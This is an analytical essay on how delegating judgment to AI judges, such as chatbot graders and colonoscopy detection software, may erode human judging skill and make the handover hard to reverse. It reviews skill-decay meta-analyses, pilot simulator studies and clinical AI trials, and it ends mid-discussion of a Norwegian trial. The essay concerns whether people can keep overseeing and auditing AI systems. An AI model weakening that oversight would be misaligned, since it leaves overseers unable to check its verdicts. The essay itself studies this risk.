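# Loss of human judging skill and the irreversible handover of judgment to AI

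## What is the claim, and what has to be true for it to hold?

An AI judge is an AI system that evaluates a piece of work, a case or another AI's output, and whose verdict people use in place of a person's. When an organisation gives AI judges a whole category of judgment, such as reading screening mammograms or grading chatbot answers, its staff mostly stop making those judgments themselves. The worry is that they then lose the skill needed to check the AI judge or take the work back, so a handover everyone meant to be temporary becomes permanent.

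Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot, and six employees grade a sample of its answers every day. The company tries an AI judge on 300 answers, finds that it agrees with the employees about nine times in ten, and lets it take over all the grading. Two years later, complaints suggest that the judge has been passing confident but wrong advice about refunds. To check, somebody has to grade a few hundred answers by hand. But three of the six employees have left, the other three haven't graded since the switch and disagree about what the grading rules meant, and the newer staff have never graded anything. The company could bring in a second AI judge, but if the two disagreed, nobody on the staff could tell which was right.

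The company had ordinary reasons for the switch, since AI judges are cheap and often accurate. In the usual set-up, which *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes, engineers give a large language model a list of criteria and have it score another model's output. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) puts the cost of having three people spend a minute each on an item at about 60 cents, while an AI judge takes two seconds and costs 1.7 cents. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI memory, the judge matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 items. But accuracy varies a lot with the subject. When *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave AI judges and medical specialists the same comparisons, they generally agreed on which clinical tool was best but differed substantially on the rest of the ranking.

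*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a common way organisations check an AI judge before adopting it. Experts rate a convenient sample, someone computes how often the AI judge agrees with them, and if the figure clears a threshold, the AI judge works alone from then on. Under this routine, people may stop grading once the validation study is done.

### The five links

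Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Handing over a category of judgment reduces how much people practise it.
2. Less practice lowers their judging skill, the ability to reach a correct verdict without AI help.
3. Lower skill weakens audits, in which people check a sample of the AI judge's verdicts to estimate how often it is wrong.
4. Weak audits and a shortage of capable judges block take-back, the return of the category to people.
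5. The process reinforces itself, because people who judge less well hand over more and so practise even less.

None of these is true by definition, and each could hold in one line of work and fail in another.

People might stay in practice after an AI judge is introduced by continuing to judge disputed cases, or a fixed share of all cases. Counting the cases they judge unaided before and after the switch would show whether this happens. Kim proposes a similar arrangement, in which the AI judge rates everything, people rate a random subsample, and a statistical estimator combines the two. In one of Kim's examples, a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings needs only 65 if the AI judge rates 2,000 items and its ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ones. The study would need at least 200 × (1 − 0.7), or 60, human ratings however many items the AI judge rated. If the AI judge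 explained 90% of the variation, that minimum would be 20. So even under this design, people judge fewer cases as the AI judge improves, and the number of ratings needed for a good estimate may be far too small to keep several graders in practice.

The step from less practice to less skill is the easiest to test directly. The usual measure is how well a person does the task with the AI switched off. If people who had stopped practising still scored as well as comparable people who had continued, the claim that less practice reduces skill would fail for that task. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes an experiment that could show this. Teams would receive a checking tool in random order, and researchers would later test everyone without it on cases with known answers. A simple before-and-after comparison is easier to run, but it cannot distinguish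 lost skill from lower effort or a change in the mix of cases.

Audits can still work after auditors lose skill if other evidence exposes the faults. Anyone can see that a program has crashed, and an amateur can check a quoted refund period against the company's policy. An organisation could test the link between lost skill and worse audits by planting known faults in the audit sample. The link would be refuted if out-of-practice auditors caught as many faults as practised ones without also rejecting more sound work. It seems strongest where an auditor can recognise a wrong verdict only by judging the case well themselves.

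An organisation cannot take judgment back from AI if nobody notices that it needs to, or if nobody is available to do the judging. The counter-evidence would be an organisation that had gone years without judging and then resumed at a bearable cost, by retraining its staff or hiring people who had kept the skill elsewhere. Gan and Gan warn that "a promise to retrain is not a reserve". They assume that skill shrinks by 10% each period and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. An organisation that needs one unit of skill throughout must then start with 1.372 units, because 1.372 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 1.

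Self-reinforcement is probably the most speculative of the five links. As people get worse at judging, the AI judge would look better by comparison, so handing over a neighbouring category would seem sensible too. Evidence against this would include reliance levelling off, or organisations noticing the decline in skill and restoring practice. The argument only partly depends on this link, because the other four are enough to lock in a single category. With self-reinforcement, the lock-in also spreads to other categories and gets worse the longer people wait.

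### Deskilling, never-skilling and outpacing

The chatbot company's trouble could have several causes, which call for different remedies. One possible cause is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The three remaining graders may have lost skill this way. The company could test this by giving them answers of the kind they used to grade and comparing the results with their old scores. If so, the obvious remedy is to have them practice grading again.

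The newer staff have no old scores. Theirs would be a case of never-skilling, meaning that they never learned the skill because AI did the work when they would have been learning it. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) suspect that never-skilling is harder to see than deskilling, since there is no decline to observe. They also report that there is still no direct evidence of it in clinical trainees, so for now it is only a plausible hazard. Refresher sessions will not help people who never learned the skill. They need a period of training in which they do the judging themselves and someone competent corrects them, which is possible only while competent people remain.

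Outpacing happens when the AI's work becomes too hard for people to judge, although their own skill has not declined. If the chatbot now drafts legal settlements, the old graders may do as well as ever on refund questions and still be unable to judge the settlements. Medicine has a parallel. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, argues that as precision medicine regroups patients by molecular markers and predicted risk, a doctor can keep every skill learned on the traditional disease categories and find that those skills no longer fit the cases. More practice on old cases does not fix outpacing. People would need new training, or tools that break the work into pieces they can still judge. The volume of work may also overwhelm reviewers well before its difficulty does, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues about AI-written research.

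Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is also easy to mistake for deskilling, but even highly skilled people show it. Switching the AI off distinguishes the two, because a reviewer who was merely deferring to the machine should judge well again at once, while a deskilled one will not.

### How irreversible?

A handover can be "irreversible" to at least three degrees. It is slow to undo if the organisation could rebuild its judging skill with months or years of effort. It is too expensive to undo if rebuilding is possible but nobody would pay for it. It is impossible to undo if no amount of money or time would bring human judgment back to the level the task needs.

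Gan and Gan's own model produces only the mildest grade. In it, an organisation with an excellent automated checker does no routine practice and does badly when the checker first fails. But it starts rebuilding skill at once, and within ten periods it detects nearly as many errors as an organisation that had kept practising. The model also assumes that training adds skill at the same rate however few skilled people remain. A profession that had lost its teachers might not recover so smoothly.

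The middle grade can arise with no loss of skill. Say the chatbot company now has its AI judge grade a million answers a month, which costs about $17,000 at the prices quoted earlier. Having three people grade each answer would cost about $600,000 and take 50,000 hours, the work of some 300 full-time staff. Because the company has built its output around the AI judge's speed, even graders who had kept all their skill could take back only a fraction of the work. Strict impossibility seems rarer. People once developed most of these skills without teachers and could presumably do so again, which would leave outpacing as the most likely route to a handover that nobody could ever reverse. The time needed to reverse a handover also matters, because a two-year rebuild doesn't help someone who has to decide this week whether to trust the judge.

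### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before there were AI judges. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when something goes wrong, which requires skills the operator no longer uses. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one", yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual to control.

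Bainbridge extended the point from manual skill to judgment, arguing that people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and develop it only by using it and seeing the results. The automated plants of the time were therefore "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This failure to develop a skill in the first place is now called never-skilling, a term that appeared four decades later. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) makes the same forecast for doctors, with the first generation to work with AI less at risk than those who follow.

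Bainbridge also noticed something close to outpacing. If engineers install a computer because it decides better than a person, a person cannot check its decisions one by one, so its human monitor has "an impossible task". The last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Much of this was reasoning supported by scattered studies, and it concerned machines whose failures tend to become visible eventually in a pressure or temperature reading. A wrong verdict from an AI judge may never set off an alarm, which if anything makes the problem worse.

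Writers on AI oversight revived the argument in 2026. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, published that July, notes that laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on a competent human overseer. It argues that people stay competent through practice, and AI now does the work that gave them that practice, so a better system can mean weaker oversight. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may lose the ability to sense when a clause was left out on purpose. Gaube and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this a central dilemma of human oversight, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the same argument about AI agents.

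The World Economic Forum article states the worry clearly but offers little evidence for it. It says that in many cases overseers could no longer do the job without the AI, but it includes no measurements of people who have stopped practising. Its most striking figures come from a test of doctoral-level science questions, on which experts score about 65% and the leading model about 94%. These figures bear on whether AI is outpacing experts, and they would be the same if no expert had lost any skill. The article also cites flight-simulator studies, but these show automation bias rather than loss of skill. Pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation misled them, although the information they needed was in front of them.

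### The case for letting skills go

Someone could accept all five links and still see little to worry about. People have given up skills throughout history and mostly been better off. *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) recalls that gunpowder put archers out of work and the printing press did the same to copyists, but both brought progress. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) offers firmer evidence for this view. It cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. A third, covering 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. On this view, judging skill is valuable only insofar as it contributes to good verdicts. If AI judges are more accurate and seldom fail, losing the skill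 is no more a disaster than losing archery was, and keeping people in practice costs money and adds errors.

Margondai and colleagues note that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI takes over the composition of thought. They treat the idea that this breaks the historical pattern as an open hypothesis with early and limited support. The evidence from older adults also bears only indirectly on the question, because cognitive impairment differs from a radiologist or grader losing skill at judging.

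A more important weakness of the historical examples here is that they are a poor precedent for categories where human judging skill is the only way to discover that an AI judge has gone wrong. An army did not need archers to find out whether its guns worked, and a shopkeeper who doubts a calculator can try another one or do the sum slowly on paper. Some AI verdicts can also be checked without judging skill, because later events show whether they were right.

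## Which skills fade without practice, and how fast?

Of the five links in the argument, psychologists know most about the second, that less practice leads to less skill. For more than a century they have trained people to do something, kept them from practicing it for a while and then tested them again. The first subjects were typists and jugglers, including some of the experimenters. In 1998 Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reprints their results and repeats the analysis on studies from the same period, but only for skills that involve movement, such as putting a golf ball or inserting a breathing tube.

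Both analyses express the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Someone who was average at the end of training and then lost one standard deviation would score below about 84% of people who had just finished training. The table gives the average change in performance, with the number of results in brackets. The movement column covers only tests scored for accuracy, and its first figure includes tests on the same day.

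| Time without practice | All kinds of task (1998) | Movement skills only (2023 rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

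Oddly, skills in the 1998 column seem to decline as much after a week without practice as after most of a year. Tatel suspects this is because several of the older studies had people memorise nonsense syllables, which they could plausibly forget within days. Movement skills barely decline in the first week but have declined a lot after six months. Both columns have few results for long gaps, which matter most for a handover. Half of the 1998 results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three came from gaps of more than a year.

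Tatel and Ackerman later published a much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covering 1,344 results from 457 reports. They found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations each month without regular use, and speed by 0.06. People had lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months.

These rates are averages, and taking them too literally gives implausible predictions. In Tatel's earlier version of the analysis, training improved accuracy by about 1.49 standard deviations, and the fitted line predicts a loss of 2.12 after two years. That would make the chatbot company's graders, after two years without practice, worse than they were before training, which is hard to believe. The length of the gap also explained only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results. In 28% of all results,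 people did better after the gap than at the end of training, though most of those gaps lasted a week or less. But many studies averaged several attempts at the later test, which probably hides some of the loss because people relearn quickly.

In the 1998 analysis, people lost more on mental tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and far more accuracy (1.02) than speed (0.33). Tatel found that accuracy declined faster on artificial laboratory tasks than on real-world tasks, by 0.11 standard deviations a month, and that simple tasks tended to fade faster than complex ones. These two findings are hard to separate because the laboratory tasks were also simpler. Even infrequent chances to perform a task slowed the loss of accuracy by about 0.06 a month, a large reduction relative to the average rate of 0.08.

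Studies of workplace training have found smaller losses. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time without practice.

These findings give conflicting predictions about judging. It should fade fast because it is mental work in which accuracy matters most, but it should fade slowly because it is complex, real-world work. The largest analysis doesn't resolve this conflict, because Tatel excluded tasks that involve no movement, including visual search, which is a large part of reading a mammogram. The figure of 0.08 a month is therefore not an estimate of how fast judging skill declines, and using it that way in a model of AI oversight would be guesswork.

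### Pilots who watch the autopilot

Airline pilots are a closer match for people who have handed over their work because, like Bainbridge's plant operators, they now mostly monitor a machine.

The classic study, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), predates most of that automation. They trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the pilots' hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and working the controls) were surprisingly resistant to forgetting if well learned, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. These included remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft was, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something was abnormal.

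Casner and colleagues tested whether the same split appears in pilots who fly constantly but leave most of the flying to automation. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. All 16 had learned to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make, but only two still practised this even sometimes. Pilots may practise less partly because they fear having their mistakes noticed. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in the airline's flight-data monitoring.

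The pilots flew an arrival on autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand without it. In both hand-flown conditions, they also flew an approach to the runway and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. The table shows how often they strayed from what the route required.

| Error | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without it |
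|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: off course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed wrong by over 10 knots | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude wrong by over 300 feet | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: off the line to the runway | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: off the descent path | – | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed wrong by over 10 knots | – | 0% | 6% |
| Missed approach: off course | – | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed wrong by over 10 knots | – | 6% | 38% |

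Casner and colleagues concluded that these skills were largely intact, if a little rusty. That seems fair for most of the table. The exception is speed during the missed approach, the busiest phase, where the difference between the two hand-flown conditions was statistically significant. (The paper's prose swaps the two conditions, but its table and its odds ratio of 9 agree with each other.)

The pilots did much worse at navigation. The experimenters took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it between waypoints, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. None of the 16 ever practised this. All but one could tune the beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how the equipment worked. They struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Seven misplaced the point at which to abandon the landing, six then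 flew the wrong heading, four never set the final approach course, and three went below the minimum safe altitude. Four failed to start a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made no such error.

The last test was the closest to judging. The experimenters secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults: an altimeter that lagged, a heading indicator that pointed the wrong way and a blockage that made every airspeed reading false. In 47 of 48 cases the pilot remarked that something was wrong. But only 69% then checked the other, working altimeters, and only 63% checked the other, working heading indicators. Twelve of the 16 pilots followed the bad altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, including all five who hadn't checked another one. Of the 16, 94% worked out the airspeed fault, 81% the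 altimeter fault and 56% the heading indicator fault. But during the airspeed fault, all but one let the aircraft come close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covered a few familiar failures.

### Does a wandering mind cost pilots the skill?

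About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. On autopilot, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director and 6.9% without it. Mind-wandering correlated with navigation errors (0.56) and more strongly with the number of stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76), but it had no significant correlation with the speed, altitude and course errors in the table above.

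Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow along mentally while the automation flies, and lose them if their minds wander. If so, an employee who thinks carefully through an AI judge's verdicts might stay sharp without doing any grading alone. The data can't establish this. Pilots whose minds wandered during the session might have made more errors because they were paying less attention that day, and weaker pilots may also be more prone to mind-wandering. With 16 people, a correlation of 0.56 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

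Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, misreports a result from this part of the study as a rate of forgetting. Casner and colleagues found that mind-wandering was associated with 30% of the variation in navigation errors. Leonidov credits them with finding that cognitive skills decline by about 30% over four months without practice, and fits a forgetting curve to that mistaken figure. On this curve, a pilot would fall below the minimum acceptable skill, which Leonidov sets at 80% of the original level, in about two and a half months.

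### Why other pilots did lose their touch

Two German studies seem to contradict the finding that hand skills last. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, without a flight director. The four groups were captains and first officers from short-haul fleets, who take off and land often, and captains and first officers from long-haul fleets, who do so only a few times a month. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than time since flight school or total hours flown, so long experience didn't make up for a lack of recent hand flying.

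An earlier experiment shows how large the gap can be between pilots with little recent practice and pilots with a lot. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. After a scripted fault disabled the autopilot, seven captains (25.9%) and two first officers (6.7%) strayed outside the limits of the licensing test at some point. These counts are small, but the captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was also more than twice as large.

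The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy, and their latest simulator sessions had involved more decision-making and less hand-flying. So this comparison alone can't show that lack of practice was the cause. The four groups in the 2016 study help account for age and rank, because long-haul and short-haul pilots of the same rank can be compared. But the two samples may overlap, so their results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

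Pilots' hand skills appeared "mostly intact" in one simulator study and eroded in another mainly because the researchers measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot missed by a wide margin, such as 300 feet of altitude or a needle all the way to the edge of its scale. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far the aircraft strayed from the ideal path throughout the approach. A pilot can fly noticeably less smoothly than before and still make no error large enough for Casner and colleagues to count.

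The studies also made different comparisons. Nearly all of Casner's pilots were out of practice at flying without the flight director, so the study had no well-practised group against which their flying might have looked worse. Casner's pilots were also volunteers. Haslbeck and colleagues warn that skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer for such tests, so they had the airline schedule nearly all of their own pilots. The German experiments didn't test navigation or fault diagnosis, so they don't contradict the finding that those skills fare worse. The results most naturally suggest that steering loses some precision without practice, while navigation and fault diagnosis can fail outright.

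I would put only moderate weight on that ordering, however.

Nobody had tested Casner's 16 pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so some of their errors may reflect hard tasks rather than lost skill. Mengelkoch and colleagues tested the same people before and after, but their pilots had stopped flying completely. Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983) also retested the same people in *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, but they studied private pilots, who don't spend their days supervising an airliner's automation. Accident records don't provide the missing comparison either. Leonidov counts 73 loss-of-control incidents on commercial jets from 2010 to 2024 and finds that investigators cited poor manual flying, late recognition or wrong control inputs in 41 of them. That count combines poor manual flying with failures to notice a problem,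 and it can't show whether the crews had ever been better.

### Is judging more like steering or like diagnosing?

The skills that pilots kept least well are probably the better guide to how judging skill fades, because grading an answer or reading a scan involves no steering. A grader has to notice that something is wrong, look for evidence that would confirm it and identify the fault, much as the pilots had to with their faulty instruments. The more worrying problems appeared in building and updating a mental picture of the flight, which Casner told Inside Science is "flat-out intellectual work".

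In the instrument test, the pilots nearly always noticed the fault, but many then failed to check it. An out-of-practice auditor at the chatbot company might likewise feel uneasy about a confident answer on refunds but approve it without opening the refund policy. If so, an audit that only tests whether people notice something odd would miss much of the decline.

The biggest difference between flying and grading is feedback. A pilot who drifts off the descent path sees a needle move within seconds, and in the altimeter test an alert sounded once the aircraft was 300 feet off. A grader who passes a wrong answer may hear about it months later through a complaint, or never. Practice without feedback presumably teaches less, so a grader might need more practice than a pilot to stay at the same level. A grader's decline could also go unnoticed for longer. None of the flying studies tested either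 possibility.

Graders also tend to stop practicing more completely than pilots do. An airline pilot still watches the instruments on every flight and lands the aircraft now and then, whereas the chatbot company's employees haven't looked at a graded answer for two years. In that respect they resemble Mengelkoch's grounded pilots more than Casner's working ones.

Other differences favour the graders. The pilots struggled largely because they had to keep track of a moving aircraft while doing several other things. A grader can usually stop, reread the rules and take another ten minutes over a difficult case. Some of the knowledge also stays in use, since an employee who no longer grades answers about refunds may still handle refunds. Graders may therefore stay good at judgments that depend on written rules and ordinary job knowledge. The skills most at risk are probably those that depend on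 having seen many cases or on judging quickly.

People may be poor at noticing their own loss of skill. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five manoeuvres fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. Examiners check pilots regularly, but unless the chatbot company tests its graders, it has only their own opinion of how well they could still grade.

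## Do doctors judge worse on their own after working with AI?

Reading scans and searching for tumours are much more like an AI judge's work than flying a plane is. Doctors look at an image, decide whether something is wrong, and may not find out for years that they missed something. Many have also used AI long enough for researchers to compare their unaided judgment before and after they began using it.

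Few researchers have tested whether doctors judge worse on their own after working with AI. Most trials of medical AI, including a large Swedish trial in mammography, compare results with and without AI help. These trials show whether the AI is useful, but not how months of using it affect a doctor's unaided performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, bases its discussion of lost skill on a single study, from Poland. A few other studies now exist, with conflicting results.

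Most of these studies concern colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back out. The doctor is looking for adenomas, which are polyps (growths on the lining) that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. Hospitals rate these doctors, called endoscopists, by their adenoma detection rate, which is the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

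### A drop at four Polish clinics

Four Polish endoscopy centres installed AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 for a trial in which the software switched on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the days without AI to see whether the doctors' unaided performance had changed.

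They compared 795 unaided procedures from about three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

| Procedures without AI | Before AI arrived (795) | After (648) |
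|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% (226) | 22.4% (145) |
| Adenomas per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% (6) | 1.2% (8) |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69). If AI caused this drop, about 60 more patients in every thousand got a clear result despite having adenomas that the same doctors would have found in the autumn.

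The rest of the table is less alarming. The fall in adenomas per procedure could be chance, and the doctors found advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, as often as before. But they found only about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, so the true rate could have risen or fallen by almost half without the study detecting it.

### Could the patients explain it?

After AI arrived, the date decided which patients had it, but no similar rule decided which patients came before its arrival and which came after. Every doctor got AI at about the same time, and no similar group of doctors continued without it, so anything else that changed between that autumn and that winter could have caused the drop.

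One big change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients seen sooner because the waiting list suddenly sped up may have fewer adenomas than patients whose doctors pressed for an early appointment. This can't be checked from the records, because they give no reason for referral for 35% of the patients before and 40% of those after.

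The patient differences that Budzyń and colleagues could measure don't explain the drop. The later patients were a little younger (a median of 59 against 62), which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the estimate. Zhou, a Stanford gastroenterologist, still thinks unmeasured differences probably remain (*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a 2025 commentary). Zhou also points out that the study has no figures for withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. Shorter inspections could have lowered the detection rate, whether doctors had a fuller schedule or had picked up the habit from working with AI.

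When the doctors used the AI software, they found an adenoma in 25.3% of 734 procedures, compared with 28.4% without it in the autumn. In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same software raised the detection rate by about a fifth. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate with AI should therefore have been about 34% (28.4 × 1.2). The actual rate was about a quarter lower than that, while the rate without AI fell by about a fifth.

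So detection seems to have declined by a similar proportion whether the AI was on or off. This pattern would appear if the patients had fewer adenomas, or if doctors had become less careful in steering the camera, since the software can only mark what the camera shows. But if doctors had only come to rely on the software to point out adenomas, detection should have fallen mainly when the AI was off.

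Before AI was introduced, doctors' unaided detection rate was higher than either rate measured afterwards, which were 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it. Comparing only the two later rates makes AI appear to raise detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI in the same way, if the doctors in the comparison group have already got worse by using it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing, for each trial, whether the doctors working without AI had used it before.

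The drop was also very uneven. The five women among the 19 doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. If the women's rate had held steady, the overall fall would have been about 2 points instead of 6. The two centres with the largest falls had started with high rates, as had the five women. Unusually high rates tend to come down at the next measurement whatever happens in between. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this regression to the mean may have contributed to the falls at those two centres.

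### Three years in Japan

A much longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the rooms had AI, and the centre split its patients evenly between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched each patient examined with AI to a similar patient examined without it, which left 4,712 patients for the analysis.

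They tracked the doctors with a running total that rises when a doctor finds adenomas more often than expected and falls when the doctor finds them less often. They separated doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of procedures before AI from those with lower rates. In procedures without AI, the higher-rate group improved over the three years and the lower-rate group did not change. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because it would have pulled the higher-rate group down and the lower-rate group up.

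Ordinary experience might explain it, though. Over three years, doctors can improve for reasons unrelated to AI, and that improvement could hide a modest loss. The study had no comparison group of doctors working entirely without AI to show how much improvement to expect. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single centre, that none of the doctors were beginners and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

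The Japanese study is also a weak test of what happens after a full handover, because half of the rooms had no AI and doctors still routinely did colonoscopies unaided. The Polish study has the same weakness, since 47% of the procedures in its second period were unaided. The equivalent for a company would be to have employees still grade half of the chatbot's answers, and few companies that adopt an AI judge would keep up that much human grading.

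### What does a detection rate measure?

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, questions the measure itself. It cites a supplementary table in which the more serious findings were significantly more common among patients examined without AI. These findings were adenomas of 6 to 9 millimetres, adenomas of 10 millimetres or more, adenomas with severely abnormal cells, and invasive cancers. Doctors working without AI found cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors by getting them to concentrate on trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones.

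This is hard to believe for cancers. Invasive cancers are usually easy to see, and an experienced doctor would have to be extremely distracted to miss half of them. It seems more likely that, despite the matching, more patients with cancer were examined in the rooms without AI. The letter argues that the differences are too consistent to be chance, but a systematic difference in which patients went to which room would also produce consistent differences. If the patients examined without AI did have more disease, that would inflate the doctors' unaided detection rate, but it would distort the three-year trend only if the imbalance grew.

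The letter is right that the detection rate is a crude measure of skill, even if it is wrong about distraction. A high rate is valuable mostly because it suggests that a doctor inspects the whole bowel carefully. But the rate counts a procedure that finds one 3-millimetre adenoma the same as one that finds a large adenoma, and the extra adenomas found with AI are mostly tiny. In a randomised trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, the extra adenomas were also mainly tiny, and doctors found advanced ones about equally often with and without AI.

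A doctor's unaided detection rate could therefore fall because the doctor has stopped looking for tiny growths, or hold steady while the doctor gets worse at finding the growths that matter. The chatbot company would have the same problem if it scored its graders on how many answers they flagged, counting a misspelt name as much as a false promise of a refund. The drop in the Polish doctors' detection rate seems to have been among smaller adenomas, though the evidence includes only a few dozen advanced ones.

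### After the AI has gone

In Poland and Japan, the doctors were still using AI on other days or in other rooms, but a Norwegian trial published in June 2026 removed it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors at three clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

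The 13 doctors performed 5,013 procedures. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that Norway's national registry uses because it doesn't depend on laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

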